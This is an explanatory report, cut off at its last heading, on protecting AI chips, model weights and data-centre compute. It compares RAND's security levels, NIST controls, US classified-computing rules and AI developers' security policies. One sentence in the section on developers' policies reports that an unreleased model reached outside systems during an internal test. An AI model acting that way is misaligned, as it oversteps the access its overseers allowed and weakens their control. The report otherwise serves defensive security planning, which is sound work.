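# Security controls for AI chips and compute in commercial data centres

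## AI data centres, what needs protecting in them, and how security is graded

Security controls for AI chips and compute are safeguards that keep people from stealing, spying on, tampering with or disabling the machines that train and run AI models. Controls include technology such as encryption, physical barriers such as guarded doors, and rules about staff. Most advanced AI chips are in commercial data centres, which cloud companies, AI developers and landlords run for profit, often for many customers at once. Governments have long protected their own classified computer systems by stricter methods, and specialists disagree about how many of those methods commercial operators should adopt. Some would extend the civilian standards operators already follow, and some would copy the methods of classified facilities. Others rely on protections inside the chip, or on tracking each chip as a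 controlled good.

### The four zones

AI data centres mainly do training, the long calculation that produces a model, and inference, the use of the finished model to answer requests. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft written for the US standards agency NIST, divides the computers in an AI data centre into four zones, adapting a scheme NIST drew up for scientific supercomputers. The draft appeared in July 2026 and was open for public comment until 25 September. It covers only the computing environment, and NIST has left the building, the power and cooling plant, the supply chain and the staff to separate work.

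The servers in the computing zone hold accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Manufacturers put high-bandwidth memory, a stack of very fast memory chips, in the same package as the accelerator. Language models need this speed because the accelerator must often reload the model's parameters to produce each fragment of a word. A large training job needs many accelerators working as one machine. Links such as Nvidia's NVLink join the accelerators within a rack, and networks such as InfiniBand join the racks into clusters of tens of thousands of chips. A running model is therefore spread over the memory of many chips, and parts of it constantly travel over the links between them.

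Training data, finished models and checkpoints sit in the storage zone. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's state, saved during training so that the operator can resume after a failure. Most of this data goes into object storage, a cheap system that handles each file as a single labelled unit and can grow to exabytes (billions of gigabytes). Data in current use sits on faster disks.

The access zone is the border with the outside world. Users and administrators log in there, and dedicated machines bring in outside datasets. An AI gateway receives customers' requests, filters them and routes them to a server that runs the model. It also tends to keep a log of questions and answers, which is itself sensitive.

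Administrators schedule jobs, configure machines and watch for trouble from the management zone. They reach each server through its baseboard management controller, a small processor on the motherboard that works independently of the main operating system. The controller lets them switch the server off and on, change its start-up settings and install firmware, the low-level software beneath the operating system. The controllers, their separate network and the software that commands them are part of the management plane. An intruder who takes control of this plane can install firmware that remains after the disks are replaced and the operating system is reinstalled. The damage can spread from one server across a cluster, according to *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a study from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank.

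### What there is to protect

The chips themselves are valuable even with no data stored on them, and encrypting data does not stop anyone from stealing or smuggling them. Protecting them takes locks, inventories and some knowledge of where they are and who is using them.

A thief can steal a model without touching the machines by copying its weights, the numbers it learned in training. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US non-profit research organisation RAND, developers reportedly spent $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). Whoever holds the weights avoids the cost of training and can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. The weights of a frontier model also fill terabytes, so copying them is easier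 to detect or block than the theft of a design idea that an engineer can remember. Training data and customers' files also need to be kept secret.

The operator must also protect the correctness of the computation. Some defective chips pass the factory's tests and later return wrong results without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. An attacker can also try to corrupt results by poisoning the training data, or by disturbing an accelerator's memory so that the model's accuracy collapses. Keeping a training run confidential doesn't prevent these problems, so operators have to screen their hardware and repeat or check calculations.

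Continuity of service is the remaining concern. Guo and Tomlinson describe sites so large that hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, and the failure of one server can halt a training run of several weeks. Frequent checkpoints limit how much work is lost. But as FAI points out, a checkpoint is a portable copy of the model, so each one the operator keeps is another copy that could be stolen.

### Who can touch what

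A single server may involve several companies. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise patients' notes. The hospital is a tenant, meaning its work runs on a cloud operator's machines alongside other customers' work. The model belongs to an AI developer, which has placed a copy of the weights with the operator. The operator leases the servers from an investment firm and keeps them in a landlord's building. This arrangement, in which one company owns the building and another owns the machines in it, is called colocation.

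The landlord's staff control the outer doors, the electricity and the cooling. They can stop the work by cutting the power, and they may be able to walk up to the racks, but they have no login. The investment firm owns the chips and decides what happens to them when the lease ends, and its repair technicians may handle disks and circuit boards. The cloud operator has the most access because it runs the management plane. On an ordinary server, its administrators could read both the patients' notes and the developer's weights while the accelerator is using them. The developer can update or withdraw its model but depends on the operator to protect the copy. The hospital sees only its own files and the model's answers. But if the operator fails to clear an accelerator's memory between jobs, the next tenant on that chip may find remnants of the hospital's data.

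Guo and Tomlinson call this arrangement a three-way "trust dilemma". Tenants want privacy for their data, model owners want protection for their weights, and operators want protection from any malicious code tenants bring in. One proposed remedy is the trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that keeps data encrypted and hidden even from the machine's operator. The problem is smaller where one company owns a site and trains only its own models there, the case that FAI studied, but that company still faces threats from employees, suppliers and outside attackers.

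### RAND's attackers and security levels

The amount of protection needed depends on who is attacking. RAND defined five classes of attacker, called operational capacity categories (OC1 to OC5), and a security level for each (SL1 to SL5). The table uses the wording reprinted in a later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The budgets in the table are upper limits for a single operation.

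| Level | Attacker it should stop | People | Time | Budget | What the attacker starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking tools, no access |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for the insider, access to sensitive systems |
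| SL4 | OC4: standard operations of leading state agencies | 100, from several professions | One year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

The budget of the attacker that each level is meant to withstand grows tenfold between SL3 and SL4 and a hundredfold between SL4 and SL5. OC5 attacks are also rarer than OC4 attacks. RAND judged that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers only the few targets a state most wants.

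To decide which safeguards each security level should include, RAND listed 38 ways to get at model weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. It consulted experts on how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. A safeguard against a method first appears at the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 for that method. Eight methods were probably out of reach for the three weakest classes but feasible for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals may never have considered them.

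Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. At SL1, a company relies largely on a cloud provider's ordinary data centre, with multifactor login and access logs. At SL2, it keeps weights only on servers, in guarded buildings with visitor logs, but does not plan for disloyal staff. SL3 adds an insider-threat programme, searches for hidden devices, and software that lets employees use the weights but makes them hard to copy. At SL4, the hardware itself limits how fast data can leave, and staff may not bring personal devices near the weights. SL5 requires a completely isolated network for weights outside production use, supervision of everyone who enters, and protection equivalent to that given to the most sensitive US intelligence. Security also takes priority over availability at SL5, so staff may not plug an outside device into the isolated network even to fix a critical fault.

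RAND intended these lists as benchmarks, not as a standard or a compliance regime. In 2024 it considered SL5 unachievable with the technology then on sale. The experts it consulted largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about each higher level. Some held that SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others held that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The definitions leave room for such disagreement. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attacker, or most of the attacker's operations, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that RAND attached no probability to "likely". The SL5 definition is weaker still, requiring only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most such operations.

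Companies seldom publish their own level. In the talk *Security* (May 2025), Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, while a few were starting on SL4 and some were much lower. This estimate was one specialist's informal impression and is now a year and a half old.

The original scale also measures only how hard it is to steal weights. RAND excluded sabotage and loss of service, so an SL3 rating does not show whether a site can keep running or keep track of its chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel scale for research know-how, which can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. They accept that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how.

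### Controls, baselines and overlays

To turn a goal such as "stop a crime syndicate" into specific safeguards, many security staff in the United States work from NIST's catalogue SP 800-53, which lists individual safeguards, or controls, each with a code. The control PE-3, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *PE-3 Physical Access Control*, requires an organisation to check each person's authorisation before letting them in, control the entrances with guards or devices, keep logs and escort visitors. Each organisation fills in blanks in the text to specify which doors the rule covers and which devices guard them, so two sites can both comply with PE-3 and still differ greatly in how secure they are.

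NIST publishes three security baselines, which are ready-made selections from the catalogue for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact. PE-3 is in all three. The high baseline has 370 entries in the listing of myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*. It adds an enhancement, PE-3(1), which requires a further check at the spaces that hold the computers. A visitor with permission to enter the building would still need permission to reach the racks.

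An overlay adapts a baseline to one kind of system by filling in blanks, adding guidance, or adding and removing controls. For scientific supercomputers, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) started from the moderate baseline and tailored 60 controls. Their earlier draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), left PE-3, the control on physical access, unchanged because supercomputers need no unusual entry controls. It added guidance to SC-4, the control on data that lingers in shared equipment, but only for the computing zone.

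The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI laboratories and data-centre companies, is drafting an overlay for RAND's highest security level, which assumes a stronger attacker. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) includes PE-3(8), an enhancement that is missing from the moderate baseline. It calls for access control vestibules, small chambers between two interlocking doors that stop one person from slipping in behind another. NIST does not say where to put them. The draft specifies every entrance and exit of the zone where protected models reside, with multifactor authentication and sensors that detect a second person.

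NIST's baselines therefore depend on how much harm a breach would do (the impact level), while RAND's security levels depend on how strong an attacker the system should withstand. A company cannot convert one into the other with a simple table. Compliance with FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest requirements for unclassified cloud services, is only one of about forty measures that RAND's benchmark for SL4 adds to SL3.

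## How governments protect classified computing

Governments grade their secrets by the harm that disclosure would do to the nation. The grade determines who may see the information, where they may keep it and which computers may process it. In the United States, Executive Order 13526 of December 2009, reproduced in the White House's *21st Century Government*, sets the grades. Companies that handle government secrets must also follow the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), published in the Code of Federal Regulations as 32 CFR Part 117. Both sets of rules exist to keep government secrets from unauthorised people, not to protect expensive machines or a company's own inventions.

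### Classifying and marking information

An official marks information Confidential if its disclosure could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage. Only the president, the vice president and officials with written authority may make this first decision, called original classification. The information must also belong to one of eight subject areas, which include weapons, intelligence methods, and scientific or economic matters that relate to national security. Officials who are unsure which of two levels applies must choose the lower one. No official may classify information to avoid embarrassment or restrain competition.

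Most people who work with secrets only carry existing classification decisions into new documents, which is called derivative classification. An engineer who summarises a Secret finding must mark the summary Secret, name the source and add their own name and position. Each part of a document normally has its own marking, so readers can tell the classified paragraphs from the rest. Items that are unclassified individually can become classified as a collection if together they reveal a connection that none reveals alone.

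Classification cost the US government $8.8 billion in fiscal year 2009, excluding the intelligence agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. The volume of classified material is still growing, and the Department of Defense introduced a new system to manage it in November 2026, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026).

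The system classifies information, and hardware takes its status from the information it holds. A commercial accelerator is unclassified when it leaves the factory because, unlike that of some military equipment, its design is not secret. If an agency uses it to analyse Secret satellite images, its memory holds Secret data, and staff must protect the server as they would a Secret document. The manual's definition of storage media covers memory chips as well as disks and paper. Whether a chip can return to commercial use therefore depends on what data may remain in it.

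The order also applies only to information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that someone produces for it. Model weights that a company trains with its own money and data normally fall outside it, however dangerous their misuse could be. A contractor that believes its own work ought to be classified must protect the work provisionally and ask the interested agency to decide. The work can be classified only if it incorporates classified information that the contractor had already received and the government has a claim to the work. A separate law, the Atomic Energy Act, makes an exception for nuclear weapons by letting the Department of Energy classify some information that private parties generate.

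### Clearance, need to know and compartments

Before seeing classified information, a person must have a clearance, sign a non-disclosure agreement and need the information for a particular task. A clearance is the government's decision, after a background investigation, that someone is eligible to see secrets up to a certain level. Whoever holds the information decides separately whether the person needs it, a requirement known as need to know. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance therefore cannot browse every Top Secret file, and a technician who repairs a classified server is not automatically allowed to read its data.

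The government, rather than the employer, decides whether a worker is trustworthy, and the employer must first show that the worker needs access for a classified contract. The Code of Federal Regulations also forbids companies from building up a reserve of cleared employees for future work. Citizens of other countries can get limited access only in rare cases, when they have an urgently needed skill and no suitable American is readily available. Even then, they may not see Top Secret or intelligence information.

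For some secrets, the government adds compartments, which are separate access lists for particular subjects. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) comes from intelligence sources and methods, and the Director of National Intelligence controls the system that protects it. A special access program restricts access to other exceptionally sensitive work. Under the executive order, only a few senior officials may create one, and they must find that the threat is exceptional and that the normal rules for that classification level aren't enough. They must also keep the number of people with access reasonably small and review the program every year.

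Top Secret material also requires stricter record-keeping. Contractors normally number each item, record every transfer and take an inventory once a year. Two authorised people must take part in destroying the material, which makes it harder for one person to report a document destroyed and keep it. This is an example of the two-person rule, under which nobody may carry out a critical action alone. Government agencies also apply it to the custody of Top Secret encryption keys.

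These procedures date from when records were kept on paper, but the manual makes some exceptions for computers. A contractor that can show it has adequate controls does not have to number every Top Secret file on an authorised system. Without this exception, an operator that saves a checkpoint every few minutes might have to number each one.

### Clearing the company

A company needs a facility clearance before its employees can work with classified information. It cannot apply for one itself, so a government agency or a contractor that already has a clearance must sponsor it for a specific contract that requires access. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), which introduced the current rules, reported that the department's inspectors oversaw about 12,500 cleared entities, from one-person businesses to some of the largest companies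 in the country.

To hold a facility clearance, a company must be organised under US law and located in US territory. It must appoint a senior manager who is accountable for security, an officer who runs the security programme and another who looks for insider threats, though one employee may fill the last two posts. All of them need clearances. Directors and large shareholders must either obtain clearances or have the board formally exclude them from classified information. The company needs separate permission to store classified information on its premises.

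The government also examines foreign ownership, control or influence. A company fails this test if a foreign interest could steer its decisions in a way that exposes secrets or disrupts classified work. Shareholdings are the most obvious source of such power, but officials also consider loans, contracts and dependence on foreign income. The remedy depends on how much control the foreigner has:

| Foreign interest | Possible remedy |
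|---|---|
| Owns shares but has no right to a board seat | The board passes a resolution that shuts the owner out of classified information |
| Has a right to a board seat but does not control the company | A security control agreement adds at least one cleared US citizen to the board as an outside director |
| Controls the company | A special security agreement leaves the owner a minority voice on the board, usually with extra approval for the most sensitive information |
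| Controls the company, which needs unrestricted access | A proxy agreement or voting trust hands the owner's votes to cleared US citizens |

A company with such an owner may also have to separate its email and networks from the owner's, and it generally can't share an address with its foreign parent. These rules would be awkward for a data centre in which one company owns the chips, another owns the building and a third runs the machines. Each subcontractor that needs classified information requires its own clearance. The Code of Federal Regulations extends the rules to some contractors that don't need classified information, if ordinary physical barriers can't stop their staff from seeing or overhearing it. A landlord's electrician who works beside a console displaying classified information could fall into this group.

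Inspectors return regularly and may arrive unannounced. The company inspects itself at least once a year, and its senior manager certifies the result in writing. It must report any suspicious contact with its staff, loss of secrets or change of ownership. A company that cannot meet the rules can lose its clearance, and must then return or dispose of all its classified material as the government directs.

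### Rooms, signals and cryptographic equipment

Contractors keep classified documents in approved safes or vaults. A server hall is too large for a safe, so it needs approval as a secure area, with strong walls, controlled doors and alarms. Under the alarm rules, staff with Secret clearances watch the signals, and uncleared guards who respond to an alarm and find signs of damage must stay until a cleared team relieves them.

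SCI requires a stricter kind of room, the sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF. Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) and its accompanying standards set the requirements. The builder has to plan security before construction starts, because someone could hide a listening device in an unfinished wall. Walls run from the true floor to the true ceiling and must muffle speech. Bars or grilles protect large ducts, which matters in a data centre because cooling needs many openings. Staff generally leave their phones outside. A government official accredits the finished room for a particular use, and later changes to the building may need new approval.

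Processors, screens and cables give off faint electromagnetic signals, and a nearby attacker with a sensitive receiver can sometimes reconstruct the data from them, even from outside a locked room. TEMPEST is the US government's name for this problem and for its standards against it. The remedies include metal shielding, filters on power lines, and a minimum distance between cables that carry unencrypted secrets and cables that leave the area. A specialist decides which measures each site needs, based partly on how close an attacker could get. A SCIF on a guarded base may need much less shielding than one in a shared office building.

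Cryptographic equipment has its own accounting system, because a stolen key could expose every message it protects. Under the manual, a contractor that holds such material opens an account with a government central office of record and appoints a cleared manager and a deputy. The manager records accountable devices by serial number, obtains a signature for each transfer and checks the equipment against the central record. If a device is missing, the office knows which one it is and who last signed for it.

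Many of these devices are unclassified until someone loads a key. An encryption unit holding a Secret key needs the same protection as the key. Once the key is gone, the unit is no longer Secret, but it remains a controlled cryptographic item and the manager must still account for it. The government therefore already tracks some unclassified hardware piece by piece, for reasons unrelated to the data stored on it.

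### Links between networks and permission to operate

Classified networks are separate from the public internet, but people still have to bring in software updates, maps and other data. The simplest safe connection is a data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction. In a typical design, a light source on the outside network sends signals through a fibre to a detector on the classified side. The classified side has no light source on that link, so no command or software fault can send data back. The sender gets no confirmation that a file has arrived, so the system usually sends extra data that the receiver can use to correct errors.

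Traffic in both directions needs a filter, often called a guard. It accepts only certain file formats, checks classification markings, removes hidden content and blocks anything that breaks the rules. A person may review the most sensitive transfers. Guards work best on simple, predictable data such as short messages with fixed fields. A large file of numbers, such as model weights, has no paragraphs or markings for a guard to check.

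A government official must authorise a computer system before a contractor uses it to process classified information. The contractor assesses how much harm a breach would do, then selects, installs and tests suitable controls. The official then weighs the remaining risk. Monitoring continues after authorisation, and a change that affects security may require a new one. The controls come largely from SP 800-53, the NIST catalogue that civilian agencies also use, and from instructions issued by the Committee on National Security Systems. President Trump ordered the committee re-established in June 2026 and set out the role of the director of the National Security Agency in overseeing such systems, according to *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026).

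Classified and civilian systems share much of their technical vocabulary but have different priorities. Unless a contract sets a higher standard, a contractor's classified system starts with moderate requirements for confidentiality and low requirements for integrity and availability. A company that copied only this starting point could protect its model weights well and still lose weeks of training to a power failure or a defective chip.

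### FedRAMP High and the defence impact levels

FedRAMP lets agencies reuse one another's security assessments of unclassified cloud services. FedRAMP High covers systems where a breach could cause severe or catastrophic harm, such as those used in law enforcement and emergency services. Its baseline has about 410 controls, roughly 40 more than NIST's high baseline. Providers must keep reporting on their security after approval.

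The Department of Defense adds its own scale, the impact levels. There were originally six, but the department merged levels 1 and 3 into their neighbours, leaving levels 2, 4, 5 and 6. The scale relies heavily on the category of controlled unclassified information, which is unclassified government information that the law requires or permits agencies to protect. Personnel files and technical drawings of weapons are common examples.

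| Impact level | Information it covers | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public and other low-sensitivity defence information | Roughly the standard of FedRAMP Moderate, reached over the ordinary internet |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information | Extra defence controls and a connection through gateways that the department monitors |
| 5 | More sensitive controlled information and unclassified national security systems | Stronger separation from customers outside the federal government |
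| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | A separate cloud connected to the department's Secret network, with cleared staff and facilities |

A provider can go from level 2 to level 5 mainly by adding controls and separating customers within its unclassified business. At level 6, the industrial security rules also apply, so the company and its staff need clearances and the cloud cannot connect directly to the provider's public cloud. FedRAMP High has none of these requirements. Top Secret systems are outside the scale, and the intelligence agencies apply their own rules to them.

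### Classified clouds run by commercial companies

Commercial companies already work under these rules. Amazon opened a Top Secret cloud region for the US intelligence agencies in 2014 and a Secret region in 2017. Microsoft, Google and Oracle have since won approval for their own classified clouds. These regions use much of the same technology as the companies' public clouds, but they run on separate machines and networks, with cleared staff. They are the best evidence that a commercial operator can meet classified standards, and they have encouraged proposals to adapt those standards for AI developers.

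Government clouds are much smaller than public clouds. In November 2025, Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of new computing capacity for the US government, spread over its Top Secret, Secret and unclassified government regions. Shortly before, it had reported adding more than 3.8 gigawatts to its cloud as a whole within twelve months. The planned government expansion is about a third of that amount and will take years.

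New software usually reaches isolated networks late, because the provider has to carry each update across the gap between networks and a significant change may need approval. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Microsoft made it available to US intelligence agencies on an isolated Top Secret network fourteen months later, in May 2024. That was a pioneering project, so later models may have arrived faster. Even a seven-month delay would matter to a company whose main product is its newest model.

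Staffing is also harder. A public cloud provider can work on a fault around the clock by passing it between engineers in different time zones. For a classified region, the provider needs cleared people, nearly always US citizens, at every hour of the day. It can't keep a pool of spare cleared employees, and when software fails, the expert who wrote it may not be allowed to see the machine it was running on.

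The extra price is harder to measure. Amazon charges more for many services in its unclassified government region than in its ordinary US regions, but it publishes no comparable price list for its classified regions. Government customers also pay for some of the security, through background investigations, inspections and accreditation. A private company building to the same standard for its own purposes would have to get those services another way, because the government clears people and buildings only for government work.

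## The case for building on commercial practice and civilian standards

Supporters of the civilian approach would start from what commercial operators already do, work out where AI equipment doesn't fit the existing standards, and write extra requirements for those cases. A company can hire guards, restrict logins and bring in auditors without a government sponsor, so operators could begin at once, with staff and auditors who already know the standards. The same rules could also apply at sites outside the United States and to employees of any nationality.

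### Guards, badges and logins

Large data centres have several layers of physical security, each open to fewer people than the last. A fence, vehicle barriers and cameras surround the site, and guards check arrivals against a list. Inside, staff open doors with a badge and often a fingerprint or iris scan as well, which stops someone using a stolen badge alone. Google says its sites have six layers and that less than one per cent of its employees ever enter a data centre. Microsoft puts people through a metal detector when they enter and leave the server floor, which makes it harder to carry a disk out.

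Data centres usually grant entry for a stated purpose and a limited time. Amazon requires employees to give a business reason and name the part of the building they need, and withdraws permission when the time runs out. Visitors are escorted. Where several customers share a hall, each customer's racks are often in a locked steel cage, so a technician working for one customer can't reach another's machines.

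Operators restrict logins in much the same way. Under role-based access, permissions depend on a person's job, so a network engineer can configure switches but can't open customers' files. Many cloud companies also avoid giving engineers permanent access to sensitive systems. An engineer who has to repair a server requests access to it, a colleague or an automatic check approves the request, and the permission expires after a few hours. Someone who steals the engineer's password the next day can therefore do much less with it.

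When a disk fails or reaches the end of its life, the operator has to remove the data. NIST's guidance describes three methods: overwriting the disk, purging it so thoroughly that a laboratory can't recover anything, or physically destroying it. If the disk is encrypted, erasing the key can purge it in seconds, though many operators shred the disk as well. Accelerators are harder to clear. Their main memory empties when the power goes off, but their circuit boards carry permanent memory for firmware. A single accelerator can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so its owner would usually rather repair or resell it than shred it.

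### What the auditors check

Customers can't inspect every data centre they use, so they rely on outside audits. The two best known are SOC 2, which is common in the United States, and the international standard ISO 27001.

In a SOC 2 audit, an accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every audit covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the correctness of processing. For a Type I report, the auditor assesses the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year. For example, the auditor might pick 25 employees who left during that period and check whether the company cancelled each one's badge on time.

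ISO 27001 concentrates on how a company manages security. The company assesses its own risks, compares its controls with a reference list of 93, and justifies any it leaves out. A certificate lasts three years, with a smaller audit every year.

Both audits give a company a reason to keep good records and correct its mistakes. But the company chooses which sites and systems the audit covers and, within limits, which controls it will use. Neither standard specifies an attacker that the controls must stop. A clean Type II report is good evidence that an operator cancels badges promptly, but it does little to show that the operator could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

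### Dividing the work in colocation

In colocation, no single company carries out all of these controls. A typical division looks like this:

| Task | Landlord | Operator of the machines | AI developer renting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence, guards and outer doors | Runs them | Reads the landlord's audit report | Usually relies on the operator |
| Entry to the cage | Admits people on the operator's list | Keeps the list up to date | May ask to see the entry log |
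| Power and cooling | Runs them | Watches temperature and power use in the racks | Saves checkpoints in case of failure |
| Failed disks and boards | May remove them on request | Wipes, destroys or returns them and keeps a record | Encrypts its data beforehand |
| Firmware and the management plane | No role | Configures and updates them | Asks for evidence that they are secure |
| Access to model weights | No role | Protects the servers that hold them | Decides which people and programs may use them |

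The audits follow the same division. An operator's SOC 2 report can leave out the landlord's controls and refer readers to the landlord's own report, which saves a landlord with hundreds of customers from hundreds of inspections. The operator's report can also list duties that customers must carry out for the operator's controls to work.

Mistakes can happen where one company's duties end and another's begin. Suppose an operator dismisses a technician on a Friday evening, and nobody tells the landlord until Monday. Over the weekend, the landlord's guards would still admit the technician, who is still on their list. Both companies may pass their audits if they follow their written procedures, because neither set requires notice at the weekend. A careful operator would write a deadline of about an hour for this notice into the contract and test whether it is met.

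### What AI developers promise

AI developers add their own protection for model weights, and four of the largest have published policies that link security to how dangerous a model could be. The newest are version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May. The table also uses Google's framework, revised in September 2025, and Microsoft's, published in February 2025.

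| Developer | Security measures | Attackers left out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for its most powerful models | States, sophisticated insiders, and insiders whom a state has recruited or coerced |
| OpenAI | A programme aligned with ISO 27001 and supported by SOC 2 Type II audits, plus extra protection for unreleased weights | Does not grade its measures by attacker |
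| Google | RAND's SL2 for most dangerous capabilities, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that automate it | At SL2, crime syndicates, insiders and states; at SL4, top-priority operations by the most capable states |
| Microsoft | For high-risk models, protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders; for critical-risk models, stronger measures that need further development | For high-risk models, states |

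Anthropic introduced ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that a new model would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. In a report that month, it described the security part of the standard as protection against non-state attackers and removed all sophisticated insiders from its scope. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, that these people were more likely to get around a model's restrictions than to steal its weights, and that few employees were capable of such a theft. This reasoning applies to the misuse of a model for weapons advice, but it gives little reassurance about a rival state that wants the weights for its own AI programme.

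The measures are stricter than ordinary commercial practice. The web page for Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists planned ASL-3 controls from October 2024, which Anthropic called non-binding. Under the plan, an employee who needs access to the weights must use a hardware security key, give a reason and get a colleague's approval, and the access is temporary. Anthropic also planned to place fake model weights on its systems as bait, search its premises for listening devices and hire specialists to attempt break-ins. Several of these controls resemble the two-person rule and need-to-know restrictions, but Anthropic can adopt them without government involvement.

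For more capable models, those that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate the work of large research teams, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4 across the whole industry. For the models that could automate research, it also recommends preventing insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive, from misusing a model to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations on its own, arguing that if one careful company paused to improve its security while the others carried on, the companies with the weakest protection would set the pace of AI development.

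The schedule is tight. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate large-scale research as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its current safety goals by then, but its main security goal, to complete a strong majority of a list of improvements to its internal systems, is due on 1 July 2027. In October 2026, Anthropic added the physical security of data centres and the security of the underlying computing platform to this work, because it is building its own sites and running more of its work directly on servers, without a cloud provider's software layer. It is therefore taking on duties that landlords and cloud companies previously carried out.

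OpenAI describes its security mainly through the standards it follows. For unreleased weights, it lists encryption, continuous monitoring, multifactor login, approval by more than one person and detailed logs. Its separate *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capabilities and while it develops one with "Critical" capabilities. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the 2025 version did not yet specify how OpenAI would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI was also tightening network access and permissions on its research systems after an unreleased model reached outside systems during an internal test.

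Google presents its RAND levels as recommendations for AI developers in general, and warns that they will protect society only if other companies adopt them too. For critical-risk models, Microsoft suggests tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network. None of the four companies promises that its current security would stop a capable state that targeted it.

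### Adapting the standards for supercomputers

Governments have mostly treated AI data centres like ordinary ones, without separate security requirements, according to the think tank New America. FAI compared the most widely used standards, including SP 800-53, ISO 27001 and SOC 2, with the needs of single-owner training sites. It found that the standards were not designed for AI training, but that many of their controls apply to it. Without an adapted standard, FAI argued, developers treat their clusters like ordinary data centres or improvise their own controls. Improvised controls are hard for outsiders to assess or compare.

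FAI's preferred solution is an overlay on SP 800-53. The nearest finished example is NIST's overlay for scientific supercomputers, SP 800-234, which Guo and colleagues published in final form on 4 May 2026. Their May 2025 draft includes an example of how ordinary office security can disrupt work on a supercomputer. Office computers log people out when they stop typing, but a supercomputer user may be idle because a calculation is waiting for another server, and an automatic logout could leave the job hanging. Guo and colleagues therefore tell operators not to log out users whose jobs are still running, and suggest tools that separate the job from the login, along with a screen lock on the user's own computer.

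Other controls needed similar changes. Scanning a huge shared file system for malicious software slows it down, and if many servers scan it, they check the same files repeatedly. Guo and colleagues recommend scanning programs as they run, and checking only one of a group of identical servers for security flaws. Encrypting all traffic inside the machine may be impractical, so operators can keep that traffic on private networks that outsiders can't reach. Where inspecting incoming data would slow it too much, they can let the original through and inspect a copy, though they may then detect an attack only after the data has arrived.

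The overlay is stricter where tighter controls do little to slow computing. Ordinary users can log in to the access zone and to the computing servers the scheduling software assigns them. Only administrators can log in to the storage and management zones. Permission to use one zone does not automatically carry over to another. Administrators should not run ordinary calculations from their most powerful accounts. Logging is most detailed in the management zone.

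An AI company could reuse much of this, but some of the assumptions don't fit. Scientific centres often let researchers bring their own programs, whereas a company training one model can usually approve a fixed list of programs. Guo and colleagues also note that a machine shared by several tenants may need its own overlay. They advise against backing up everything, because intermediate results change often and "have little innate value". In AI training, however, the intermediate results are checkpoints, and one may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a thief.

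The starting baseline also differs. Guo and colleagues chose the moderate baseline so that the overlay would suit many kinds of supercomputer. FAI recommends the high baseline for frontier training because a theft could harm national security as well as the company.

### NIST's threats and remedies for AI data centres

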